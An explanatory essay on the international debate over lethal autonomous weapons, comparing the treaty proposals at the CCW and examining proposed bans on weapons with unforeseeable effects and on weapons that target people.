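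According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, the paper proposed that states commit to outlawing fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". They would also commit to regulating other lethal weapons with autonomous features by preserving human responsibility, ensuring "appropriate human control" and reducing risks.

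Article 36 urged the seven to abandon the first formula, calling it incoherent and unable to draw a useful boundary. People design, load and launch every weapon that armies use today, so hardly anything is completely outside human control. Even the radar-seeking munition in the valley was under some human control, because a commander ordered the launch, although nobody could influence the munition afterwards. If ordering the launch is enough control, the ban covers almost nothing.

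The formula is partly defensible because it would forbid an armed force to let a system launch itself or take on new missions without orders, possibilities that may become more realistic. The 2021 outline similarly suggests that humans should approve any substantial change to a mission's parameters, but it allows machines to carry out some of the steps from identifying a target up to engaging it. Article 36 also found parts of the paper's discussion of "appropriate human control" useful and advised the seven to build on them.

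China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides the weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable". An unacceptable system has five features:

- it carries enough explosive or other means to kill;
- no human intervenes or controls it during the entire task;
- nobody can stop it after it starts;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

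China proposed a legal instrument, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, against weapons that meet all five criteria. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law of war centre at the US military academy at West Point, stresses that a weapon that fails any one of the criteria escapes the ban. A weapon that meets the fourth would already be unlawful under the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. China's first tier is therefore smaller than the American one, although China would make it binding.

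The paper also leaves a gap between its categories. Acceptable weapons are "always under human control", and people can suspend them at any time. The radar-seeking munition without a live link fits neither category. Nobody can suspend it, so it is not acceptable, but it does not kill regardless of target or expand its own abilities, as unacceptable weapons do. China may not regard the gap as final, since it says its five characteristics are not a complete list and invites more work on the criteria for autonomy and evolution.

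A group of mainly Latin American states wants a much broader ban based on control. Argentina and others' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) would forbid states to develop, produce, possess, acquire, deploy, transfer or use autonomous weapons designed for attacks outside "meaningful human control". Unlike most proposals, it defines the phrase. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon effectively and to "deactivate, terminate, or abort" its operation. On a strict reading, any munition that cannot be recalled after launch would be outside meaningful human control.

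The article on prohibitions also covers weapons that do not comply with IHL and "the dictates of public conscience". Read literally, the "and" means a weapon would have to fail both conditions, which would shrink the ban considerably. Anand and Puscas treat the two as separate bans, which is probably what the sponsors intended. Eleven states sponsored the 2022 text. In 2023 fourteen submitted a draft protocol, according to the UN disarmament office's document list (UNODA): Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay.

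### A first tier that also covers weapons that target people

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would also ban any weapon whose target profile represents people, even if the weapon is predictable and under control. Suppose the technicians in the valley had loaded the munition with a soldier's heat signature and outline instead of a library of radar signals, and kept the same boundary, time window and commander. The ICRC would ban this munition. The American-led draft articles would let the commander use it if people could anticipate and control its effects. The munition would also pass the French and German test, because a responsible commander had ordered the launch.

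The Group of 10 asked for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons in 2021, but eight of its members then co-sponsored the 2022 draft protocol, which has no such ban. The protocol would forbid only weapons that cannot distinguish between civilians, enemy combatants and combatants who are out of the fight. A weapon that can do so could lawfully target soldiers if it met the other conditions.

The chair's rolling text did not adopt the ban either. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, the group Article 36 praised the draft's "two-tier structure of positive obligation and prohibition on control" but listed weak treatment of anti-personnel weapons as one of two major gaps. The draft suggested restricting targets to military objectives by nature, which would help indirectly because a weapon confined to tanks and radars could not select people. In its August 2026 comments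 on the July draft report, the ICRC (2026) still asked for both the ban and the restriction.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Banned | Regulated | Would it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | Weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain; weapons that target people | Types of target, duration, area, scale and situations of use; supervision and ability to intervene | Yes, as new law |
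| Stop Killer Robots | Unpredictable weapons and weapons beyond meaningful human control; weapons that target people | Human control over all other autonomous weapons | Yes, as a treaty |
| France, Germany and partners, 2021 and 2022 | Weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Human responsibility, appropriate human control, risk reduction | Left open, with measures at national level |
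| Australia and others, 2023 (with the US, UK, Japan, Canada and South Korea) | Weapons incapable of lawful use, including those whose effects people cannot anticipate and control | Measures for distinction, proportionality, precautions and accountability | No new obligations |
| Argentina and others, 2022 text of the draft protocol | Weapons for attacks outside meaningful human control; weapons that cannot comply with IHL or public conscience | Control throughout a weapon's life, legal review, biased data, registers, annual reports | Yes, as a CCW protocol |
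| China, 2022 | Weapons with all five "unacceptable" features | Weapons always under human control, through measures that each state chooses | The ban would; the rest is national |
| 42 CCW parties, 2025 | "Some types" of LAWS, as in the chair's text | Design and use of the others | They want to negotiate an instrument but do not say whether it should bind |

The proposals agree most on the second tier. In 2021 the ICRC asked for limits on types of target and on "duration, geographical scope and scale of use". The American-led draft articles of 2023 contain nearly the same list, as does the chair's rolling text of November 2024. But the ICRC wants these limits to be legal requirements, whereas the draft articles, which come from the states that most resist new law, list them among potential precautions that developers should consider.

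France, Germany and China would leave more to national practice. Their papers ask states to keep some form of human control and train their personnel, and China's also asks for ethical norms. Neither these papers nor the other proposals set a maximum area or duration. They all leave such numbers to commanders, national rules or later negotiations, whereas the mines protocol specifies 30 days and eight grams of iron.

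The two tiers can exist with or without a treaty. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022) lists "legally binding instruments" and an option "that prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL" (international humanitarian law) as separate proposals. A government that supports "two tiers" may therefore want either a treaty with new bans or a document that sorts weapons by the law that government already accepts.

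### Who stands behind the approach

The broadest joint statement in favour of the approach at the CCW before the final year of talks was a working paper of 26 November 2025. Brazil and others (2025) submitted it to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties, with Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland acting for 42 parties in all:

- Europe: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.
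- Latin America and the Caribbean: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay.
- Africa: Angola, Lesotho, Mozambique, Nigeria and Sierra Leone.
- Asia and the Pacific: Kazakhstan, Nauru, New Zealand, Pakistan and Palestine.

Kiribati and Thailand, which are not parties, associated themselves with the paper as observers.

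The paper calls the two-tier approach "widely supported" and says that the chair's rolling text follows it. It calls the text a sufficient basis for negotiations and says that the signatories are ready to begin them within the CCW. Twelve of the fourteen sponsors of the 2023 draft protocol signed, as did France and Germany, whose first tier is far narrower. The paper does not list the weapons to be banned, which helps to explain how so many states could sign despite disagreeing about the first tier.

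None of the eleven states behind the 2025 version of the draft articles signed, so there were NATO members among both the signers and the non-signers. China, Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye did not sign either. The Netherlands, whose ambassador was chairing the talks, also did not sign, although it had sponsored the 2022 paper. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the text, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are just over half of the CCW's 128 parties, which decide by consensus.

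### Russia's objection

Russia does not accept that autonomous weapons need new rules. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, days after the expert group adopted its report, the Russian delegate said that the country's position on regulation had not changed and that international law, including IHL, already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, Russia did not see "any convincing arguments" for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions".

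This puts Russia's position closer to that of the American-led group than one might expect from their politics. Anand and Puscas found that every proposal they compared, including Russia's 2022 paper, treated weapons that cannot comply with IHL as prohibited, but that the proposals differed on whether this needed new law. Neither Russia nor the American-led group called for new law in their 2022 papers. The United States and its partners were willing to put the prohibition in writing, along with a set of measures, as long as the text created no obligation.

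The objection has some force against the narrowest first tier, which forbids only what the law already forbids. It has less force against a ban on weapons that target people, because supporters of that ban admit that it would be new and argue for it on its merits. Russia also offers little in place of common rules. Its 2022 paper recommends legal training for troops and legal advice for commanders, and says that soldiers should apply its provisions "with due regard to the situation" while working to ensure "the unconditional implementation of combat tasks" in compliance with IHL. Another government would find it hard to tell from this what Russia forbids its commanders to do with autonomous weapons.

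Russia nevertheless welcomed the consensus report and hoped the Review Conference would endorse it. Russia wanted the expert group to continue under a new mandate, but as "a forum for discussions".

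## Should weapons with unpredictable effects be banned?

A ban on autonomous weapons with unforeseeable effects probably has broader support than any other specific ban proposed for the first tier. The ICRC asked for one in 2021, and the American-led draft articles of 2023 and the chair's drafts both contain versions of it. The ICRC repeated its request when the Review Conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Governments can agree on the rule partly because it doesn't specify how much a commander must be able to foresee.

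### What the ban forbids

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use". To anticipate the effects, a commander must be able to tell before launch what the weapon might hit and what harm might follow. To limit them, the commander must be able to keep that harm within the law, such as by restricting where or when the weapon can operate.

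The natural reading is that the ban covers any weapon whose effects a commander either cannot anticipate or cannot limit. For example, a commander might know that a munition will dive at every lorry it meets but be unable to prevent it, or might draw a tight boundary around a mixed convoy without knowing which vehicles the software will match. Someone looking for a loophole could argue that the ban applies only when a commander can do neither, but that would allow the munition that dives at every lorry.

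Part of this is already law, since Additional Protocol I counts an attack as indiscriminate if the attackers use a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the protocol requires. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* describes an earlier chair's summary that offered a similar statement about autonomous weapons as a possible basis for consensus. The explicit duty to anticipate effects is the more useful addition because it focuses on what the commander knows before launch.

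The ban depends on a weapon's effects, not on how its software works. An army could use a recognition program that no engineer can explain, as long as its results in the planned attack are foreseeable. The ICRC's 2021 proposal was stricter because it also required that people be able to explain a weapon's effects. In its comments on the July 2026 draft report, the ICRC therefore paired the ban (then paragraph 32) with paragraph 39(c), which required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

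The ban stayed in the text through the last week of talks, but its wording seems to have changed. In December it began "It is prohibited". On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its final report, Türkiye's delegate listed paragraph 32, which contains the ban, among the formulations "expressed as must", according to the automatic United Nations transcript. The change matters little in practice because the text is non-binding.

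Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody can use lawfully. The chair removed the paragraph on this subject on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" would risk weakening obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without that paragraph, the ban on unforeseeable effects applies when someone uses a weapon, and no provision beside it covers building one.

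The chair also softened a December rule requiring states to ensure that the people operating LAWS understood the systems' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. He decided that understanding is hard to guarantee, so the September text requires only that people *can* understand these things. He described the adopted report in the same way the following week, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting. Taken alone, the softer rule would be satisfied by giving the crew a clear manual, even if they never read it. The chair also acknowledged that some delegations did not accept certain terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of IHL, but he kept the paragraph and added an explanation of what the terms meant there.

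### Where the unpredictability comes from

Some of the unpredictability comes from the surroundings. When the crew drove the radar into a school yard, the software in the radar-seeking munition worked as expected, but the munition had no way to detect that its surroundings had changed. Fog, smoke and snow alter what a sensor receives, and an enemy will also try to deceive it. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people by having it watch Marines walk around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot without being noticed, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one walked up behind branches stripped from a fir tree.

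Even a simple weapon is unpredictable in this sense, and it becomes less predictable the larger the area it searches and the longer it spends there. The obvious remedy is to limit area and time, and those limits belong to the second tier.

Software that engineers train rather than write poses a different problem. Technicians can read a library of radar signals line by line, but a neural network trained on thousands of pictures of tanks contains no such list. Its rule for what counts as a tank is spread over millions of numbers adjusted during training, and engineers learn the rule mostly by testing the network. According to Anews, AI may make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, depending on its design and use.

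A neural network trained to recognise targets may learn a different rule from the one its engineers wanted. For decades, researchers on radar recognition have relied on MSTAR, a set of radar images of tanks and other military vehicles that an American programme collected in the 1990s. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Weijie Li and colleagues (2023) traced part of the networks' success on these images to the ground around the vehicles, since each type tended to appear against its own background. A network can score well this way and then do badly when the same tank stands in another field. In 2025 Yongxiang Liu and colleagues published ATRNet-STAR, with more than 190,000 radar images of 40 types of vehicle in varied scenes. The variety makes the background less useful as a shortcut, though no dataset will include every place where a commander might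 use the weapon.

A network that stays fixed after training will normally give the same answer for the same picture. The uncertainty comes from people's limited knowledge of the network, and they can reduce it by testing more.

A weapon's effects are much harder to predict if it keeps learning during use. Its test results then apply to an earlier version of its software, and two munitions from the same crate may come to recognise different things. The December draft dealt with in-flight learning in a second-tier clause on systems that significantly change their own mission parameters. A munition might arguably comply with that clause if it kept its boundary, time window and order to attack tanks but changed how it identified tanks. But it would be a strong candidate for the ban on unforeseeable effects.

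In-flight learning would be the easiest of these difficulties to cover with a rule that an engineer can check, because the only question is whether the recognition software can change after launch. Such a rule would still allow an army to retrain its software every night and send it out each morning with little testing.

### Recognition outside the training conditions

Recognition software usually does worse on material that differs from its training data, and a small difference can be enough. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. They attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder, a difference a person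 would hardly have noticed.

Military examples are rarer because armed forces seldom publish such results. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles. Engineers had trained it on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then gave it data from another sensor that looked down on several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson estimated that the program was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence scores implied 90% accuracy.

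The confidence scores are the more worrying part of that result for anyone writing rules on autonomous weapons. An engineer might set a munition to strike only when its confidence exceeds 90%, expecting it not to attack in doubtful cases. If the scores stay high when the software fails, the threshold won't stop the strikes it was meant to prevent.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a decision-support system that marks possible targets in images and video for people to assess. Bloomberg reported figures from the corps in February 2024 showing that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was closer to 60% and fell below 30% in snow. A person still decided on each attack, so Maven's errors did not lead directly to strikes, as they could in an autonomous weapon.

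These figures date from 2021 and 2024, and newer software may well handle snow and unusual camera angles better. Each figure also describes a single program, and neither source gives enough detail to repeat the test. But much civilian research has also found that accuracy in one setting is a poor guide to accuracy in another. A commander who has only one accuracy figure for a weapon therefore needs to ask what conditions it was measured in.

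### The same munition in two places

Even an accuracy figure that holds everywhere does not tell a commander enough, because the civilian share of the matches depends on which vehicles are in the area, as in the earlier example of troop carriers and lorries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a munition recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks wherever it is used, and that an army considers using it in an area with ten tanks.

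| Place | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Tanks recognised | Civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks | Civilian share of all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet track | 10 | 20 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Busy main road | 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| Main road after the tanks have left | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The figures are averages over many such areas. The last row shows why old intelligence is dangerous. If the tanks leave an hour before the munition arrives, the munition is as accurate as before, but every match it makes is wrong.

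The calculation can also set a limit on the number of civilian vehicles in the area. With ten tanks present, a commander who would accept one civilian vehicle in every ten matches could use the munition among up to about 105 civilian vehicles. For a commander who would accept one in a hundred, the limit would be fewer than ten. To make the main road as safe as the quiet track, engineers would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000.

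The assumption that the rates stay fixed is the weakest part of the example. If snow cut recognition of tanks to 30% and raised the rate of mistaking civilian vehicles for tanks to 5%, the munition on the quiet track would match three tanks and one civilian vehicle on average. A quarter of its matches would be wrong, even though the track had looked safe.

Most people would accept the munition on the quiet track and reject it on the main road, but the legal reasoning is less obvious. If one treats the mistaken strikes as incidental harm and applies proportionality, a commander might defend the attack on the main road by arguing that hitting ten civilian vehicles is not excessive compared with destroying nine or ten tanks. On the ICRC's reading, however, an attack is indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, whatever the value of the tanks. The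 ICRC might even have doubts about the quiet track, where the chance of at least one mistake is about 18% if each vehicle carries an independent risk of 1%.

### A ban on a weapon or a limit on its use

In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, the United States asked whether concerns about autonomous weapons are about a type of weapon or about how people use it. It gave the example of a missile that can select and engage enemy tanks. If an operator identifies a particular tank and fires at it, the US military calls the missile semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to loiter over an area without identifying a tank, the missile could count as autonomous.

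Likewise, the munitions on the quiet track and the main road differ only in where they are used. The December draft reflected this. It prohibited LAWS that are indiscriminate by their nature "in all circumstances", but left those words out of the ban on unforeseeable effects and referred instead to the circumstances of use. So although the rule is among the prohibitions, it works mostly as a limit on use. It is less sweeping than the phrase "banned weapon" suggests, since an army could keep the munition and use it lawfully in the right place.

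Some weapons would fail almost everywhere an army might realistically send them, such as a munition that learns in flight, has no boundary and can stay up for days. A rule against developing such weapons would prevent commanders from having to decide about them under pressure, but the chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture that might have led to such a rule. Supporters of a stronger rule could ask for that paragraph to be restored and still accept that most weapons need a judgement about place and time.

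A limit on use also depends on people who may have little information. The commander on the main road has to estimate how many civilian vehicles will pass, how many tanks are still there and whether the munition's error rates apply in that weather. If the army has never tested the munition in snow, nobody can anticipate its effects in a snowstorm. Read strictly, the ban makes this lack of knowledge a reason not to launch, which would be valuable even if the ban never removed a weapon from any arsenal.

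### How much predictability is enough

The draft set no numerical threshold and referred instead to what IHL requires, which lawyers disagree about. The second tier of the December draft contained a parallel provision, under which states "should" ensure that those responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control a weapon's effects. Anyone applying the draft would have had to decide when a weapon only failed the "adequately" standard and when it was prohibited.

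No weapon's effects can be predicted with certainty, so a more practical standard is to compare autonomous weapons with people. A state could require that a weapon make no more mistakes than a trained crew with the same information in the same place. But armies record human mistakes unevenly, which makes the comparison less reliable, and a weapon that makes many mistakes could pass if it were compared with a poor crew.

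States could also agree on a maximum error rate. The CCW's mines protocol sets a precedent with its figures for self-destruct mechanisms. But a cap on the software's error rate alone would be misleading, because a 1% rate that is tolerable on the quiet track would be terrible on the main road. A cap on the expected share of matches that are civilians would fit the example better. Commanders would have to estimate the traffic, and governments would have to say openly how many wrong strikes they are willing to accept. None of the main proposals includes such a cap.

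Any number would need evidence to support it. Suppose engineers want to be 95% sure that a munition mistakes no more than 1 civilian vehicle in 100. By a standard statistical rule, they must test it on about 300 different civilian vehicles, and it must make no mistakes. For 1 in 5,000, the rate that would make the main road as safe as the quiet track, they would need about 15,000. The test vehicles would have to resemble those on the road where the army plans to use the munition, and the light and weather would have to be similar. The engineers would have to start again after any change that affected recognition.

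Tests can mislead even when engineers do them honestly. The M85 was a bomblet, scattered by cluster munitions, that was designed to destroy itself if it did not explode on impact. Trials had suggested that about 1% or fewer would remain as duds. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern (2007), in *M85*, examined sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war and found a rate nearer 10%. The governments that wrote the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempted only munitions with particular design features, such as having few bomblets that can each detect a single target, rather than setting a maximum failure rate.

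That experience is a reason not to base a ban on test scores alone. A sensible ban would combine a judgement about the place with conditions an inspector can check, such as whether the recognition software can change after launch and whether the army tested it in the season and terrain where it plans to use it. Hard cases would remain, but commanders would find it harder to claim they had foreseen effects that nobody had tested for.

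### Do other weapons and people do any better?

Opponents of the ban can point out that every weapon is uncertain to some degree. The Butt report, a 1941 British government analysis of night bombing, found that only one in three crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. A radar-seeking munition with a fixed library of radar signatures is far more predictable than those bombers, even though no person chooses its exact target.

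The uncertainty of an ordinary weapon is often easier to plan around than that of trained software. Artillery shells scatter around a chosen point, and gunners have tables of how far they scatter in various conditions, so they can estimate the danger to a house 500 metres away. Recognition software can make an error anywhere in the search area, with any vehicle that resembles a tank in some way nobody thought to test. This is a reason to demand more evidence about trained software than about a shell. It does not show that autonomy as such is unpredictable, and the draft's wording did not assume that it is.

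People can also be wrong after careful observation. In August 2021 American personnel followed a white car through Kabul for about eight hours, concluded that it was carrying explosives and destroyed it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. If software could make fewer such mistakes, banning it would lead to more deaths. Soldiers did better than software in the Army figures from 2024, but that may not last.

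The ban would not stop an army from using software that was better than people, provided that someone could foresee what it would do in the planned attack. A program might do better than a crew on average and still fail badly in conditions that nobody had identified. A commander needs to know what those conditions are and cannot learn this from the program's average performance.

This is more serious for software than for crews, because an army can install the same program in thousands of munitions. If each mistake is independent, a 1% error rate means an occasional stray strike on one of the twenty civilian vehicles on the quiet track. But all twenty might be the same model of lorry, which the software mistakes for a tank only in a particular low light. The error rate over a hundred days could still be 1%, with no mistakes on ninety-nine days and twenty on the other, when a swarm of munitions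 could destroy the whole convoy within minutes.

Shared faults also make a second check less useful. Suppose an army allows a strike only if two munitions both classify a vehicle as a tank. If their errors were independent, both would mistake the same civilian vehicle for a tank only once in 10,000 vehicles, and the expected number of mistakes on the main road would fall from ten to 0.1. Both would still recognize about nine of the ten tanks. But two copies of the same program looking from a similar angle tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds little. An enemy who learns how to fool one munition can also fool the others the same way.

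People can share errors too. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American planners mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply office, and later checks missed the error because the databases did not show the embassy in the right place. Once engineers find a software fault, they can correct it in every munition at once, while retraining every crew takes much longer. But finding the fault can be hard, because a munition without a live link destroys its camera and memory when it strikes. Unless someone examines the wreckage, the army may record a burnt-out lorry as a tank.

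## Should weapons that select people as targets be banned?

A ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects would still allow an army to use a munition that selects enemy soldiers as targets, as long as the commander could foresee whom it would hit. The ICRC and several campaign groups want states to ban such munitions too, however well they work. States disagree about whether existing law forbids them, so this ban would add more to the law than a ban on unpredictable weapons.

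### What the ban would forbid

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed adding a paragraph to the expert group's July draft report. The paragraph would prohibit states, in all circumstances, from developing and using LAWS designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also cover LAWS "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons".

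The words about presence, proximity and contact come from the law on landmines. They cover any weapon that a person sets off, such as a gun that fires at anything warm that crosses a line, even if its software has no category for people. The words about target profiles cover a munition that searches for a human outline, a uniform or a particular face.

The paragraph mentions developing and using these weapons but not producing, stockpiling or selling them. A state could argue that it may buy and store a finished weapon. Negotiators could close that gap by copying the longer list of forbidden activities in the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines.

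The July draft did not ban weapons that select people as targets, and the 2026 elements that the group adopted on 4 September almost certainly do not either. The chair did not mention such a ban when he listed the adopted report's main contents to the preparatory meeting the following week, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Russia and Türkiye, which oppose new obligations, would also have been unlikely to join a consensus on banning a whole class of weapons.

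Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants in the chair's online consultation with observers on 28 January 2026 wanted an explicit ban on systems that target people. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), from the same day, includes bias and the loss of human dignity among its reasons for a ban. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* calls the ban critical for protecting civilians but unlikely to win acceptance soon. Stop Killer Robots now wants states to take up the ban in negotiations.

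### Whom the law protects, and for how long

The legal argument depends on how long a target's status lasts as well as on what sensors can detect. A commander must judge an autonomous weapon's strikes before launching it, so the ICRC argues in its position paper that the weapon may attack only targets whose legal status will probably stay the same until it strikes. A warship will still be a warship forty minutes after launch, but a soldier may by then be unconscious or a prisoner, and a civilian who was carrying ammunition to a gun crew may have gone home. The ICRC finds it "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile the use of autonomous weapons against people with this requirement.

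Appearance is also an unreliable guide to who may be attacked. Army medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients without losing their protection from attack, and in many countries farmers and shepherds carry rifles. A munition designed to detect people with rifles would target all of them, as well as the soldiers it was meant to find.

A much better sensor would solve some of these problems. It could detect a medic's armband from a kilometre away, a man on the ground who has stopped moving, or raised hands. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that it would be unethical to deploy autonomous weapons that could not reliably recognise surrender, and it is physically possible for engineers to meet that condition one day.

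The software would have to be very reliable, though. In a hypothetical offensive where 200 soldiers surrender and the software recognises 95% of the surrenders, the munitions would still attack ten of those soldiers. Because Article 41 depends on recognition, a commander might claim that nobody was there to recognise the surrenders. If courts accepted that defence, an army could weaken the rule by removing its own soldiers from the scene.

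No sensor can determine intent, such as why a civilian is stealing weapons from a base, or make the commander's pre-launch judgement about a person nobody has yet identified. The ICRC would therefore still object to the improved weapon, while those who think that IHL regulates only results might not.

Bias raises a similar difficulty. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group in March, lists biased automated killing among the reasons for a ban. Part of the problem is technical. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to about 35% for darker-skinned women but below 1% for lighter-skinned men. Engineers can reduce such gaps with better data. But if an army decides that any man of a certain age near a certain road is a fighter, accurate software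 will only apply that prejudice more consistently.

### The argument from dignity

Some opponents would object to an autonomous weapon even if it never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they have no morality and cannot die. He added that if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, no amount of technical competence could justify deploying one.

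The objection is to how the decision to kill is made. Suppose a munition correctly identifies an enemy soldier in the valley and kills him. The commander who launched it was thinking about a search area, and the engineers were thinking about shapes and temperatures. Nobody considered this man and decided that he should die. In Heyns's view, this wrongs the soldier even though IHL allowed his enemies to kill him.

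Critics answer that such deaths were common in war long before software. An artillery crew usually knows nothing about the individuals under its shells, and a bomber crew may see only coordinates. Supporters can reply that the gunners at least chose a place because they believed enemies were there at that moment. This choice makes the gunners more answerable for the attack, but it hardly means they considered each victim.

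In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey accepted that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways. But she pointed out that they are not unique in this, and advised opponents of the weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

Suppose machines become more accurate than people, so that in a hundred attacks soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians and machines would wrongly kill five. Heyns's position implies that having a human decide is worth the five additional deaths. Most governments would find that hard to defend in public, and many people would probably abandon Heyns's argument. Others would say that this comparison assumes that only the number of deaths counts, which is the point in dispute.

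Better sensors therefore affect the dignity argument least. That argument is also the hardest to confine to autonomous weapons, because anyone who takes it seriously has reason to object to much ordinary shelling.

### Police, repressive governments and armed groups

The ICRC also expects these weapons to spread beyond armies. In war, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy soldier who is eating lunch. Police, by contrast, work under human rights law, which permits force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. An officer has to consider whether to talk, wait or make an arrest. A weapon that fires when it detects a human outline does so without considering those options, however accurate its sensors are.

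Police already borrow military technology. In 2016, Dallas police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. An officer controlled the robot, so it was not an autonomous weapon, but the episode shows how quickly police can put a machine to a new use.

A CCW protocol might not cover this danger. The convention applies to armed conflict, and its parties explicitly excluded riots and other internal disturbances when they extended it to civil wars in 2001. A ban on using a weapon in war does not necessarily bind police either. Many police forces use tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids as a method of warfare. The ICRC's wording would help because it also covers development, and a state that never develops such a weapon for its army has none to pass to its police. But a government could still claim to be developing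 one only for its border guards.

Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people. In Manila in 1986, marines in armoured vehicles stopped in front of crowds of protesters instead of attacking them, and President Marcos fell within days. Human Rights Watch warned in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that a dictator with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about such refusals. Better sensors would make this danger worse, because a weapon that can find one dissident's face in a crowd is far more useful to a secret police force than one that can barely distinguish people from objects.

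Armed groups are a harder case for supporters of a ban, because no treaty would stop a militia from putting freely available recognition software on a hobby drone. A ban would mainly keep more capable weapons out of the arsenals that such groups buy from, steal from or inherit when a government collapses. It might also create a stigma. About fifty armed groups have signed the Swiss organisation Geneva Call's pledge against anti-personnel mines, although they could not join the mine treaty. Better sensors would not weaken the argument about proliferation, because a reliable weapon attracts more buyers.

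### Could machines be more humane than soldiers?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war better than human soldiers, notably in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A frightened soldier who is unsure whether an approaching man is armed may shoot first to save himself. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait until the man opens fire. It also has no desire to avenge a dead friend, and it can record everything it does.

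Arkin relied partly on a US Army survey of more than 1,700 soldiers and Marines in Iraq in 2006. Fewer than half of either group agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating non-combatants. These answers were self-reported, but people are more likely to hide such behaviour than to invent it. Russia makes a similar claim for LAWS in general, but without such evidence.

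The survey shows that soldiers behave worse than the law demands, but it does not show how a machine would behave. No army seems to have published a trial in which autonomous weapons and soldiers faced the same mix of fighters and civilians. Arkin supported a moratorium on using the weapons until they met the required standard, so his argument is less opposed to a ban than people often suppose. He and supporters of a ban disagree mainly about whether it should be permanent. A ban on development could prevent the research that might prove him right.

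Most of the advantages he describes come from distance and don't require autonomy. The operator of a remotely controlled robot is not in danger and can wait for the man to shoot, and the robot can record the operator's decisions. An army can therefore get calmer decisions while a person still chooses the target. This reply doesn't hold if the radio link fails, and it is weaker if one tired operator has to watch twenty robots.

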